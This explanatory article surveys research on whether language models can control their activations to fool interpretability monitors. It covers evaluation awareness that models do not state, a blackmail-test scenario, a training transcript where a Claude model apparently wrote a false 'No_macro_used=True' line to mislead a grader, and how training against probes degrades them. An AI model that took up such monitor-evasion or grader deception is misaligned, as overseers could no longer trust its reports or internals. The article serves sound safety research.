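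The benchmark has six measures. Five use d′, which here is usually the difference an instruction makes to the average projection, divided by how much the projection varies between sentences without an instruction. The sixth, Dial Rank, is a correlation.

| Measure | What it tests | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Engage | Does the concept rise when the model is to think about it? | 0.74 to 16.06 |
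| Suppress | Does it fall below its level with no instruction? | −0.35 to 1.45 |
| Dial Rank | Do four requested intensities come out in the right order? | 0.35 to 1.00 |
| Temporal Control | Does it appear in the requested part of the sentence? | −0.22 to 6.77 |
| Coverage | Does it rise even on the type of word where it is weakest? | −0.54 to 4.03 |
| Layer Targeting | Does it concentrate at the requested layer? | −0.04 to 0.05 |

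Most models could strongly activate a concept and adjust its intensity. They could also place it roughly where the researchers asked, most reliably at the end of the sentence, but no model could confine a concept to a single layer. When told not to think about something, nearly all of them reduced it only to about the level it would have had if nobody had mentioned it.

Kowalski and colleagues combine the six measures into one score, S. They first convert each d′ to a value p, where D is the d′ that counts as full control on that measure:

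p = ½ + ½ · d′ / D

For Dial Rank, the correlation replaces d′ / D. If G is the geometric mean of the six values of p, then S = 2G − 1, where 0 means no control and 1 means perfect control. A low value on any one measure lowers a geometric mean more than it would lower an ordinary average, so a model with full marks on four measures but no ability to suppress a concept or target a layer would score only about 0.59. For three of the measures, full control is defined as slightly better than the best model in the study, so the scores are better for comparing models than for measuring how much control any one of them has.

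The scores ranged from 0.059 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B to 0.538 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, one of the oldest and smallest models tested. Size made no consistent difference. In a forum post about the work, *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs*, the researchers add that the newest model scored lowest in five of the seven families. In Google's Gemma family, for example, the score fell from 0.389 for Gemma 2 9B to 0.351 for Gemma 3 27B, then to 0.249 and 0.175 for the two Gemma 4 models.

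The benchmark cannot establish that newer models have less control over their activations. Kowalski and colleagues suggest that newer models may exert control in forms that a single concept vector does not capture. Their results offer some support for this, because the Jacobian lens also had the most trouble finding the concept in the Gemma 4 models and GPT-OSS 20B when they were told to think about it. A low score could therefore mean that a model is harder to read. The evidence from Claude is also mixed. Lindsey found that older models typically had a larger gap between the two instructions, whereas the Jacobian lens paper found that larger models tended to bring up the target concept more often.

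Ordinary training seems to produce the ability. Kowalski and colleagues tested published snapshots of two Olmo models from different stages of training. S rose from between about 0.09 and 0.23 early on to 0.38 by the end of the main training on text, and was 0.40 and 0.42 in the finished models. As far as the researchers know, nobody trained any of the models in the study to control their activations. The rise may partly reflect better instruction-following, since a model that ignores instructions cannot score well on this test.

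Copying a sentence is easy, and a harder task might leave a model less capacity to think about something else. The researchers tested this by having Gemma 3 27B factor polynomials while thinking about a concept. Its accuracy fell from 96% on the easiest problems to 11% on the hardest. The concept remained detectable on all but the hardest problems, where the result was uncertain. Thinking about the concept did not make the answers less accurate.

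A commenter on the forum post questioned whether this counts as controlling activations. The model might store a description of its task, such as "avoid bread", in a different form from its ordinary representation of bread. The researchers replied that this would still be in the spirit of what they measure. The distinction matters more for an interpreter than the reply suggests, because a readout for the concept will miss a stored instruction to avoid it, though a readout designed to find such instructions might detect it.

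Kowalski and colleagues also found that activation monitors usually missed concepts that models were told not to think about, although they point out that anyone reading the transcript would have seen the instruction. Some of these misses may not be errors. If a model told not to think about bread has brought its bread-related activations back to their usual level, a monitor that reports no sign of bread may be right.

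### What does a partial change cost the interpreter?

A model would not have to erase a concept completely to make it hard to detect. Suppose that a probe for deception has a d′ of 3 and raises false alarms on 1% of honest transcripts. As in the fingerprint example, its threshold is then 2.33 standard deviations above the honest average, and it catches about 75% of deceptive transcripts. If the scores follow normal curves of equal width, the share that it catches at any other d′ is

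hit rate = Φ(d′ − 2.33)

where Φ gives the proportion of a normal curve that lies below a value. With a d′ of 1, the probe catches only 9%, even though the average deceptive transcript still scores well above the average honest one.

If 100 of 10,000 transcripts are deceptive, the interpreter would catch 75 of them in the first case and 9 in the second, with about 99 false alarms each time. To catch 75 in the second case, where d′ is 1, the interpreter would have to lower the threshold so far that about 3,700 honest transcripts triggered alarms. Whether a model can cause such a drop in d′ depends on whether it can lower a score as well as raise one.

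### Can a model learn to move a score that nobody explains?

In the copying test, the researcher names the concept. A model trying to fool a monitor might not know what the monitor measures, and would have to learn from the monitor's results. Neuroscientists use neurofeedback to study a similar skill in people. In a typical experiment, a person in a brain scanner watches a circle whose size depends on their brain activity and tries to make it bigger, without knowing how the researchers calculate its size. People can learn to do this with practice.

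*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to language models. The researchers showed a model sentences about moral and immoral behaviour, each labelled 0 or 1 based on the model's activations. They then asked it to write a new sentence that matched one of the labels. The model's activations shifted toward the requested label, and the effect grew with the number of examples. The researchers concluded that models can control some of their activations, mainly along directions that have a clear meaning or account for much of the variation between sentences.

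Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, object that this does not require access to activations. Anyone who read the examples could notice that kind behaviour gets a 1 and cruelty gets a 0, then change the activations simply by writing a kind sentence. In another version of the test, Ji-An and colleagues supplied the final sentence themselves and still found an effect. Aoki and colleagues reply that the model may have been preparing to write a kind sentence before the researchers substituted their own. Lindsey makes a similar point and concedes that it partly applies to the copying test too.

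Aoki and colleagues therefore had the model repeat one sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, the model received a score from 0 to 100 but wasn't told what it measured. The scores came from probes for sentiment, moral acceptability or truth. For example, some sessions rewarded activations that looked more positive, and others rewarded activations that looked more negative. The probe scores tended to drift in the same direction in both kinds of session, and also when the model received random scores.

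The sessions that rewarded opposite directions differed significantly in 45 of 120 comparisons, always by a small amount (less than half a standard deviation). Aoki and colleagues conclude that the models showed no reliable control. That is fair, but because the researchers had corrected for the number of comparisons, chance should have produced far fewer than 45 significant differences. More than half of the 45 concerned sentiment. A high score is good news, so receiving one may make a model's activations look more positive without any control on its part. This is conjecture, but it would explain why sentiment was the easiest property to move.

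### Separating control from good guesses

The dispute remained open because neither experiment could show why free writing worked so much better than repeating a sentence. Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) designed controls to find out in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*. They distinguish three reasons a model's score could rise. The first is that the model works out from earlier scores which sentences do well, which needs no access to its activations. The other two do involve control. The model could consult its activations when choosing what to write, or it could process a sentence differently, regardless of who wrote it.

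To test whether models consult their own activations, the researchers had a second model write the sentences. It saw the scores, which still came from the first model's activations, but it could not access those activations. If the first model raised its own score more than an equally skilled model without that access could, the access would be the likely reason. Using a fixed sentence goes further because it removes the choice of words, so the score can respond to feedback only if the model processes the same sentence differently.

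The scores came from 42 readouts, most of which the researchers chose because they are hard to guess from the text. One measures how sharply the activations change direction from one token to the next. The researchers scaled each readout so that 100 points covered the range from the 1st to the 99th percentile of ordinary sentences. They also ran matching sessions with random scores to control for changes that would have happened anyway.

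When allowed to write freely, Gemma-4-31B moved its own scores by 24 points over 20 turns, and Qwen3.5-27B moved its own by 11. The other three models moved theirs by at most a point. But Gemma and Qwen moved other models' scores by similar amounts, and no model was significantly better at moving its own scores than another model's. The two successful models seem to have been good at learning which sentences score well, as Aoki and colleagues had suspected.

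With a fixed sentence, seven of the ten models showed no control. The other three scored slightly higher when told to raise the score than when told to lower it. The gap was largest for Qwen3.5-27B (1.8 points), followed by Qwen3.6-27B (1.1) and Gemma-4-31B (0.4). Each gap compares two opposite instructions, so the average movement in either direction was half as large. The effects were statistically significant, so these three models do have some control.

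An effect of 1.8 points would make little difference to a monitor. If the scores of ordinary sentences follow a normal curve, it is about 0.08 standard deviations. Even if the model used the whole effect to hide deception, the probe in the detection example would catch about 72% of deceptive transcripts instead of 75%.

Baldelli and colleagues tested this more directly with monitors for six properties, including deception and truthfulness. Eight models repeated sentences that a monitor had flagged and tried to raise or lower the monitor's score. On average across the monitors, no model learned to lower the score. Qwen3.5-27B could raise it by about a point, but only when it was not told what the monitor measured. Three other models tended to move the score in the wrong direction. Letting the models reason in writing before each repetition did not give them lasting control. Similarly, in the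 replication of Lindsey's test, neither of the two Qwen3 models could lower a deception probe's score when instructed to.

During these sessions, the monitors' scores for the same sentence drifted by tens of points, whether the feedback was real or random. An interpreter who compared readings from the start and end of a long, repetitive conversation could easily mistake this drift for a change in the model's honesty. So far, such accidental drift is a much bigger problem for monitors than anything these models have learned to do from feedback.

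### Why do the two studies give such different results?

Kowalski and colleagues found large effects in most models, while Baldelli and colleagues found tiny ones in a few. The most obvious reason is that the first study named a concept and the second gave a score. A model told to "think about bread" already has a representation of bread to use. If it is given only a score, it has to find the direction that determines the score, and twenty or thirty scores provide very little information for searching a space with thousands of dimensions (2,880 in GPT-OSS-20B).

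This cannot be the whole explanation, because Baldelli and colleagues told the model what the score measured in half of their sessions, and telling it rarely helped. For most readouts this is understandable, since a model can't think about "a fixed direction" among certain statistical components of a network the way it can think about bread. But the monitors measured familiar things such as deception, and naming them made the models do worse.

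The content of the sentence probably matters too. Kowalski and colleagues chose sentences unrelated to bread, so a model only had to add the concept or leave it out. Baldelli and colleagues used sentences that their truthfulness monitor had flagged as false, so a model would have had to weaken something the sentence itself evokes to lower the monitor's score. The two studies agree on this point, since hardly any model in the benchmark could push a concept much below its normal level. Neither study had models copy a sentence about bread while trying not to think about bread, which would be a fairly direct test of this explanation.

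None of the models in these studies had been trained to control their activations, but Baldelli and colleagues note that other researchers have successfully trained models to evade activation monitors. The open-weight models in the neurofeedback studies were fairly small, with at most 70 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the most capable models.

### From a changed reading to a false belief

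Even with much better control of its activations, a model would need other abilities to manipulate an interpreter. In the copying test, the researcher chooses the concept and tells the model whether to raise or lower it. A manipulative model would have to make these choices itself, which requires predicting what evidence a particular person will look at and what that person will conclude from it. In the 491 case, for example, Anthropic's researchers looked at features, an attribution graph, a verbalizer's descriptions and the model's simulation of the user. To lead them to a false conclusion, the model would have had to change the relevant activations so that all four supported that conclusion, or at least so that nobody followed up on the disagreement, while still producing the same answer.

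Models are better at adding concepts to their activations than at removing them, so planting misleading concepts seems more feasible than hiding real ones. But planting concepts can also leave evidence. When Sonnet 4.5 thought about citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens showed "thinking" and "focused" as well as "orange". An interpreter who saw those words might wonder why the model was concentrating on something other than the sentence.

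None of these experiments tested for manipulation, meaning changing a readout to mislead someone. They did not vary what a reader would conclude, and they had no reader to mislead. Baldelli and colleagues came closest, in sessions where they told models that a monitor was reading their internal states, and the models did worse in those sessions. Whether models have any reason to use the control they have depends partly on whether they recognise that someone is examining them. No published study appears to have measured whether a model's changes to its own activations led a person to believe something false.

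## What changes when the thing examined knows it is being examined?

Unlike a fingerprint, a language model might change when someone examines it, because it responds to everything in its prompt, including clues about who wrote the prompt and why. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or unstated, that it is being tested. This can mislead an interpreter even if the model does not recognise that anyone is reading its activations. If the model behaves better when it recognises a test, activations recorded during tests will be a poor guide to how it behaves elsewhere.

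Developers usually measure evaluation awareness by having another language model search the target's written reasoning for remarks about tests. Such remarks can be common enough to spoil an assessment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment for this reason.

A model that rarely mentions being tested may still recognise tests, so a low count of such mentions is not reassuring. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites tests of two Claude models by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Opus 4.5 raised the possibility of a test unprompted 11.0% of the time, and its successor, Opus 4.6, did so 2.3% of the time. But when the institute asked afterwards whether the interaction had been a test, Opus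 4.5 recognised 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 recognised 45.5%. Anthropic's system card for the later Claude Mythos 5 similarly reports that evaluation awareness and reasoning about grading were "significant, and not always verbalized".

### Why is there no ground truth?

To check a tool that detects unstated awareness, researchers would need to know which prompts the model had recognised as tests. Nobody can observe this directly, and the obvious substitutes all have problems.

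Asking the model afterwards whether it thought it was being tested changes the situation, because the question suggests a test and the model can now combine clues from the whole conversation that it had not put together while answering. It might also answer dishonestly. Donnelly and colleagues point out that sorting prompts by where they came from does not work either. Ordinary users sometimes try to trick a model in ways that look like a safety test, and a model may treat a real test question as an ordinary request.

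Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore looked for indirect evidence. They started from a safety test of whether Claude Opus 4.6 will blackmail an engineer named Kyle after learning that he is about to replace it and is having an affair. In one transcript the model declined and never mentioned a test in its reasoning, but a natural language autoencoder (NLA) described its activations with the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

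A single description is weak evidence because verbalizers often confabulate. So the researchers varied conditions that should make the model more or less suspicious, and checked whether the descriptions changed too. They took descriptions at fifty points in each response, had another language model grade them, and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any of the fifty referred to a test. Two researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

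### Three checks on the readings

The first check compared tests with ordinary use. On ten of 16 evaluations, the NLA found signs that the model was aware of being tested in more than 5% of transcripts. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test. The model stated this awareness in more than 5% of transcripts only on the blackmail test. The researchers also ran the NLA on 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude for programming. It flagged two, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

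For the second check, the researchers altered the model's activations. They computed a vector from the difference between a prompt saying that the model was being tested and a matched prompt that did not, then added or subtracted it at every layer. On all six evaluations, including two sets of exam questions on which the model had not mentioned a test, adding the vector raised the share of transcripts flagged and subtracting it lowered the share.

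In the third check, Claude rewrote the user's prompts for eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry problem became a message from someone who had just run a sample in the lab and wanted help identifying it. The share of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

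Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that NLAs can detect unstated evaluation awareness. The three results fit that conclusion, but each has another possible explanation. Test questions and staff conversations differ in their wording, and so do the original and rewritten prompts. A verbalizer that had recovered only the style of the text would also refer to tests more often when the text looked like a test. Some of the descriptions counted as aware support this explanation, such as one that calls a programming task "Consistent with swebench task format". Recognising the format of a well-known benchmark is not quite the same as suspecting that a test is under way. The second check avoids this problem because it does not change the prompt. But if the added vector was still in the activations that the verbalizer read, the verbalizer may have been describing the vector.

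The percentages mean little on their own. The grader judges fifty descriptions per transcript, so if it wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, it would mistakenly mark about 5% of transcripts as aware. The error rate in ordinary use is also uncertain, because with two errors out of 50 the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 14%. The researchers say the measure is useful for comparing conditions, not for estimating how strongly a model suspects a test.

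### Can any tool pick out the right transcripts?

Donnelly and colleagues tried to supply the missing ground truth about when a model thinks it is being evaluated. They trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that write the symbol § in their answers whenever they think someone is evaluating them. Further training removed most of the remarks about tests from the model's reasoning but kept the symbol.

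When the system prompt identified the model as one of this family, the model wrote the symbol in answer to 99.7% of exam questions from the MMLU benchmark but only 5.0% of harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. Telling the model that it was being evaluated raised the HarmBench rate to 94.3%, while telling it that it wasn't being evaluated lowered the rate to under 1% on every set of prompts the researchers tried this with. The symbol was therefore somehow connected to the idea of evaluation, and not just a habit triggered by certain question formats.

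The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from the model's activations before it appeared. They compared ten probes, 22 ways of scoring the Jacobian lens, and activation oracles. The best lens score ranked a prompt that led to the symbol above one that did not 71.7% of the time (the median across four benchmarks), compared with 66.1% for the best probe and 63.2% for the best oracle. If the scores follow normal curves of equal width, these rates correspond to a d′ of about 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. They overstate the tools' accuracy, because the researchers picked the best version of each tool after seeing the results. On one benchmark, none of the three clearly beat chance.

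This is discouraging, but the answer key is imperfect. The symbol tended to appear on prompts that the original model had said looked like test questions. It was slightly less likely to appear where the original model had suspected an ulterior purpose behind a request. In simulated workplace scenarios like the blackmail test, the model almost never wrote it, even when told that it was under evaluation. So the symbol may mean something closer to "this looks like an exam question" than "someone is testing me". Donnelly and colleagues also did not try an NLA, so their results do not contradict those of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues.

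Heidari and colleagues also found that probes worked better on groups of prompts than on individual ones. They built probes from 16 pairs of prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", and applied them to six open-weight models. At the best layer, the probes separated an honesty benchmark from real user conversations more than 70% of the time in every model. But a prompt's probe score hardly predicted whether the model would mention a test in its response. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models a random direction in the activations predicted this at least as well.

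Part of the reason is that at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign that it was aware of being tested, which leaves little to correlate with. Still, the probes may largely detect what kind of text the model is reading. Two models already showed the separation before any of the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, so it may have nothing to do with concealment. However, pushing activations towards the evaluation side made signs of awareness more frequent in the responses of three of the four models where the researchers tried it, so the direction has some relevance.

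There is good evidence that models respond internally to signs of a test, but little evidence that any current tool can detect whether a model recognised a particular test. It is also unclear how much recognition changes behaviour. Donnelly and colleagues cite studies in which models that mention tests behave more safely, and another in which adding or removing such remarks had at most a small effect on the models' answers.

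### The macro and the grader

In reinforcement learning, a grader, which may be a program or another model, scores each attempt by the model in training, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model that learns what the grader checks for might learn to mislead it.

In a training transcript, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro, a shortcut that expands into a longer piece of code, in a script that was supposed to contain none. At the top of the script, it set a variable, "No_macro_used=True". It wrote no explanation, but according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the NLA's descriptions contained explicit reasoning about a grader and presented the variable as a way to mislead it.

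Anyone can check that the statement is false by reading the script. The motive is less certain. The model may have written the variable as a label for the instruction it had been given, or set it before writing the part that broke the rule. The descriptions support a worse explanation, but they are claims about a model's inner state, and nobody has been able to score such claims for accuracy. A verbalizer trained from a copy of a Claude model has also learned a good deal about graders and how models cheat them, and could have used this to make up a plausible story.

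Rerunning the task with different prompts would help to decide between these explanations. If the model included the variable to please a grader, the variable should appear less often when the prompt makes clear that nobody will grade the script, and it should change if the grader is said to prefer macros. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a similar test in a simpler case, where a system prompt rewarded even numbers and the user asked for an odd one. Increasing the promised reward made Opus 4.6 more likely to give an even number. Its answer therefore depended on what the grader wanted, though the behaviour was also sensitive to small details of the prompt.

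If the NLA was right about the macro, the model was trying to mislead a reader of its *output*, which is a reason to take the idea of a manipulative model seriously. Misleading a grader took one line of code, but to mislead an interpreter, the model would have had to change the activations from which the NLA produced its descriptions. It evidently did not, because the descriptions revealed the trick. Perhaps the model did not represent anyone reading its activations, or perhaps it did but could do nothing about it, since models have little ability to remove a concept from their activations. The transcript is not enough to tell which. None of the studies of evaluation awareness described here varied whether the model had reason to expect an interpreter.

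### How can training produce misleading internals without intent?

Developers would like to use interpretability to train models as well as to inspect them. If a probe can detect deception, they could penalise the model whenever the probe's score is high. The danger is that training can lower the score by making the probe worse at detecting deception instead of making the model less deceptive. This can happen without the model planning it.

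The mathematics shows where the trouble comes from. Let y be a text that the model writes, π(y) the probability that it writes it, and s(y) the score that the probe assigns from the model's activations. Training reduces the average score by following its gradient, which says how the average would change with each of the model's parameters:

∇E[s(y)] = E[s(y) ∇log π(y)] + E[∇s(y)]

The first term makes the model less likely to write texts that score highly, which is what the developer wants. The second term changes the model's activations so that the same text gets a lower score. A developer can leave out the second term, or have a frozen copy of the original model do the scoring. The copy's activations never change, so a given text always gets the same score and the second term is zero.

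*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compared these options. In one experiment, a model had to combine numbers to reach a target and could cheat by opening a forbidden file. Ordinary training raised the share of attempts that cheated from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. Penalising the probe's score nearly eliminated cheating, with or without the second term. But including that term reduced the original probe's accuracy at recognising forbidden actions from 98% to 57%, where 50% is chance. Without it, accuracy stayed between 87% and 90%.

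They found the same pattern when they trained models not to write harmful answers. The table gives results for one of these models, Mistral 7B. The last column shows how often the original probe scored a harmful answer above a safe one, on the same 1,000 answers each time.

| Training method | Harmfulness score (0 to 1) | Safe requests answered | Original probe ranks correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
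| None | 0.70 | 98% | 87% |
| Penalty through the probe, both terms | 0.16 | 98% | 64% |
| Score from a frozen copy | 0.01 | 80% | 84% |

The 1,000 answers did not change, so the fall from 87% to 64% is entirely a change in the readout. The two methods in the table also differ in other ways, but adding only the second term to a method that had worked well damaged the probe too. An interpreter who kept using the probe would miss much of the harmful content it used to catch.

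In these runs the behaviour improved even as the readout got worse. Other researchers have found cases where training against a monitor hid an unwanted behaviour without removing it. Fel and colleagues avoid the common term "obfuscation" for such effects because it suggests an intent to conceal. Training reinforces whatever lowers the penalty, and the model doesn't need to represent a probe or a person reading one for this to happen.

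A new probe, trained on the altered model's activations, ranked the answers almost as well as the original probe had at the start. A simple precaution, then, would be to retrain probes after every round of training and treat a large gap between the old and new ones as a warning. This may not always be enough, because in a small artificial network, the researchers found that repeatedly removing a concept could leave it in a form that only a more complex detector could find. Their largest language model had 32 billion parameters, and they say the results may not hold for frontier models.

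The frozen copy protects the activations, but training can still exploit the text. When the researchers trained for longer, the answers turned into long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which scored as harmless but were useless. An interpreter would then see an accurate reading of a bad answer. This is probably the better failure, since anyone who reads the text can notice it.

### Does gradient descent find the blind spots?

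Fel and colleagues' results bear on an older argument about whether to train against interpretability tools. A common objection was that no tool covers everything a model might represent, so training would push unwanted thoughts into the gaps. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, replied that this standard is too strict. He argued that what matters is whether gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters, would ever find activations that fool the tool, not whether such activations could exist. If researchers understood gradient descent well enough to see the reason for each proposed change, they could tell whether it was responding to the penalty in the right way.

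The answer to Hubinger's question is now fairly clear for a simple probe. Gradient descent weakened the probe within 50 updates. Fel and colleagues also prove, for a simplified network, that when a developer blocks one direction that carries a useful concept, training immediately begins to rebuild the concept elsewhere. These results vindicate the objectors about simple probes. They also give some support to Hubinger's second point, because the failures followed from the mathematics of training and the researchers could predict where to look for the missing concept.

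A more cautious proposal is to keep the tools out of training and use them only to reject finished models. This puts much less pressure on the readout, but some remains. Suppose a probe catches 75% of deceptive models, and a developer whose model fails starts again until one passes. If the training method always produces a deceptive model, the developer will need four attempts on average and will always end up with a deceptive model, even though the probe catches 75% of them as expected.

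### How do psychologists test for feigned symptoms?

Forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, unlike fingerprint examiners, regularly deal with subjects who shape the evidence. A defendant may malinger by inventing or exaggerating a mental disorder, for example to be found unfit to stand trial.

One method is a validity test, which looks harder than it is. The examiner might show someone fifty pictures, then fifty pairs of pictures, and ask which picture in each pair they saw before. People with genuine memory problems tend to do well on such tests. Someone pretending to have them may not realise this and may give too many wrong answers.

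Some people score worse than they would by guessing. Someone who remembered nothing would get about 25 of the 50 right, and would get 15 or fewer only about once in 300 attempts. A person who scores 15 almost certainly recognised many of the pictures and avoided them. Such a low score is strong evidence, but the method only catches people who give too many wrong answers. Someone who deliberately got 30 right would look like a person with a very poor memory. Test designers therefore set the passing score well above chance, at a level that most people with real impairments can reach, and accept that a few will fail.

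A failed test is stronger evidence of feigning in groups where feigning is more common. Suppose a test catches 70% of people who feign and wrongly flags 10% of those who don't. If 30% of a group feign, 75% of those who fail are feigning, but if only 5% feign, the share falls to about 27%. If someone from the second group fails two such tests, and the tests make their mistakes independently, the probability that the person is feigning rises to about 72%. This is one reason to use several sources, such as medical records, relatives' accounts and observation on a ward when the person doesn't think they are being assessed.

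The logic of below-chance scores carries over to models in part. If a model scored far below chance on a multiple-choice test, it would have to contain information about the right answers. This is an inference, but Fel and colleagues reported a closely parallel result. After they trained Mistral through the probe for 400 updates, the original probe ranked harmful answers above safe ones only 30% of the time, so anyone who reversed its scores would have had a usable detector. In a person, a result like this suggests an intention to deceive. Here it came from a training penalty that had pushed the scores too far, so a below-chance result in a model is evidence of knowledge but doesn't settle whether there was intent.

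Checking several sources against each other carries over less well to AI models. A person's hospital records do not depend on what the person says in an interview, but a model's reasoning, behaviour and activations all come from the same computation. Anthropic is suitably careful about this in its system card for Mythos Preview, and treats agreement between probe readings, behaviour and the model's own reports as modest evidence that they track something real. The system card also describes features for "fake smiles" and "hidden struggle" that became active when the model wrote about not wanting to perform emotions it did not feel. The researchers thought that these might simply reflect the words the model was writing, since a feature that represents faking can be active when the model writes about faking without doing it.

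Looking for deception also creates bias. DiCiro and Sreenivasan (2025), in *A Forensic Science-Based Model for Identifying and Mitigating Forensic Mental Health Expert Biases*, warn that a referral note saying that a defendant is suspected of malingering can lead an evaluator to look for signs of it and overlook real illness. Experience can have the same effect. They describe an expert who has concluded from thousands of cases that anyone who reports both seeing and touching a hallucination is pretending, and who therefore never considers that heavy drinking can cause this. An interpreter who has read a great deal about scheming models could easily take the word "secret" in a readout as a sign of scheming and not consider other explanations. Assuming that a model may be manipulating its interpreters therefore lowers the amount of evidence they require before concluding that it is.

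### What about staged crime scenes?

A killer who arranges a room to suggest a burglary or a suicide comes closer to manipulating an interpreter. The scene is meant for an investigator, and it works only if the killer has correctly guessed what the investigator will look for. Investigators try to find details that fit the story but not the physical events, such as glass on the wrong side of a broken window, or emptied drawers with the jewellery left behind.

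Case files cannot show how well this works. A murder successfully staged as a suicide is recorded as a suicide, so the known stagings are only the ones that failed. The signs that investigators learn from them may be signs of clumsy staging. To measure how many stagings investigators miss, researchers would have to stage scenes themselves and count how many the investigators detect.

Interpretability has the same problem. If a model had ever successfully misled its interpreters, the published account would describe the model as innocent. We know about the macro transcript because the NLA's descriptions looked suspicious, but it doesn't show how many other transcripts looked fine but weren't.

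The investigators' approach amounts to looking for things that make sense only if someone is watching. It may still be useful for models, although nobody appears to have tested it on them. If nothing else in the script used the variable "No_macro_used", its only possible function was to inform a reader. The equivalent inside a model would be a concept that shows up clearly in readouts but doesn't change the output when researchers remove it. That would not prove manipulation, since models probably carry plenty of information they don't use, but it would be a reason to look further.

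### Where does the comparison with forensic work break down?

Researchers studying a model have some advantages over a psychologist assessing a defendant. A defendant's first test affects the second, but researchers can run the same model from the same starting point as often as they like, changing one sentence of the prompt each time. They can also weaken the model's representation of a test, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did, whereas a psychologist cannot make a defendant forget that the interview is an assessment. This makes manipulation by a model easier to investigate than manipulation by a person, at least in principle. The most direct experiment would keep the task the same, vary only whether the prompt gives the model reason to expect someone to read its activations, and compare the readouts with facts that the researchers know independently.

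Experiments that subtract a vector for evaluation awareness need controls. If the model behaves worse afterwards, it may have been hiding its true behaviour, or the subtraction may have damaged something else. Subtracting a random vector of the same size would help researchers tell which.

It helps examiners that a model does not remember its last examination, but its successor may have learned about it, because published descriptions of tests can end up in training data. Donnelly and colleagues cite research suggesting that models that know how evaluations are designed score as safer even when they never mention a test. Lawyers create much the same problem when they coach clients before a psychological assessment.

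The interpreter also faces a problem that a forensic examiner does not, because a verbalizer that begins as a copy of the target may share its blind spots. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that the verbalizer might report honestly even when the target would not, since training rewards it for capturing what is in the activation. That depends on training having overridden whatever the verbalizer inherited from the target.

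The most serious difference is that researchers less often know the true answer. Those who test fingerprint examiners know whose finger made each mark, and those who study malingering can ask healthy volunteers to pretend to be ill. With models, the closest equivalent is to train in a behaviour and see whether anyone can find it, but it is hard to be sure that the trained behaviour is the one that matters. In the § experiment, the researchers knew exactly when the symbol appeared but could not be certain that it appeared because the model had recognised a test.

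## Does controlling what the interpreter sees, and when, carry over?

Some forensic safeguards can be used without knowing the true answer. A laboratory can keep irrelevant information from its examiners and control when they receive the rest. That these procedures would carry over to interpretability is an inference, and even in forensic science the evidence that they work is limited.

### How do laboratories control information?

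The simplest procedure is to remove information that is irrelevant to the task. According to Gibb and Riemen, an examiner searching for a fingerprint needs to know what object it was on and where, what the surface was like, and which method made the mark visible. The suspect's alibi and criminal record are irrelevant. Examiners can't filter out such information themselves, because they would have to read it first. One solution is the case manager model, in which a case manager who knows the whole case gives the examiner only what the analysis requires. Thompson (2018) examined this model for bloodstain and handwriting analysis in *Developing Effective Methods for Addressing Contextual Bias in Forensic Science*.

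Experts disagree about which information is relevant. In a survey that CSAFE summarises, forensic analysts directly contradicted each other about the relevance of 45 of 64 items. They agreed more about personal information on suspects and victims, which most considered irrelevant.

Filtering also cannot deal with information that is both necessary and biasing, such as the suspect's own fingerprint. *Sequential Unmasking* (2008) proposed controlling the timing instead. A DNA analyst would interpret the crime-scene sample and document the result before seeing the suspect's profile. The analyst could still change the interpretation afterwards, as long as the changes were on record. Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, objected that a record of changes makes bias easier to see but does not prevent it. They proposed a stricter version, Linear Sequential Unmasking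 (LSU), in which the examiner:

1. studies the crime-scene evidence alone and records its features
2. states how confident they are in each judgement
3. compares the evidence with the suspect's sample
4. revises the record only within set limits, and logs every revision.

The limit could be a maximum number of changes, or a rule that examiners may add features but not delete them. It could also depend on confidence, so that an examiner could freely revise a tentative judgement but would need a colleague's review to change a confident one.

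Dror and Kukucka expanded the method in 2021 to cover work that involves no side-by-side comparison, such as pathology. In the expanded version, LSU-E, three criteria determine the order in which examiners receive information. Biasing power is how strongly the information pushes them towards a particular conclusion. Objectivity is how little its meaning depends on who reads it, and relevance is how essential it is to the task. Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022), in *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions*, turned these criteria into a worksheet. Users rate each piece of information from 1 to 5, with low scores for information that should come early. The worksheet's authors suggest these ratings, among others:

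| Information | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample from the crime scene | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Suspect's sample, compared directly | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Ranked list from a fingerprint database | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Another examiner's decision | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Suspect's confession | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The ratings draw on experiments but are judgements, not measurements. Quigley-McBride and colleagues also apply the worksheet to the Mayfield error, where the examiners worked from a ranked list. They suggest having a colleague run the database search and shuffle the candidates. The examiner would see the computer's ranking only after reaching a decision, and would have to justify any change of mind.

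### Does controlling the order reduce bias?

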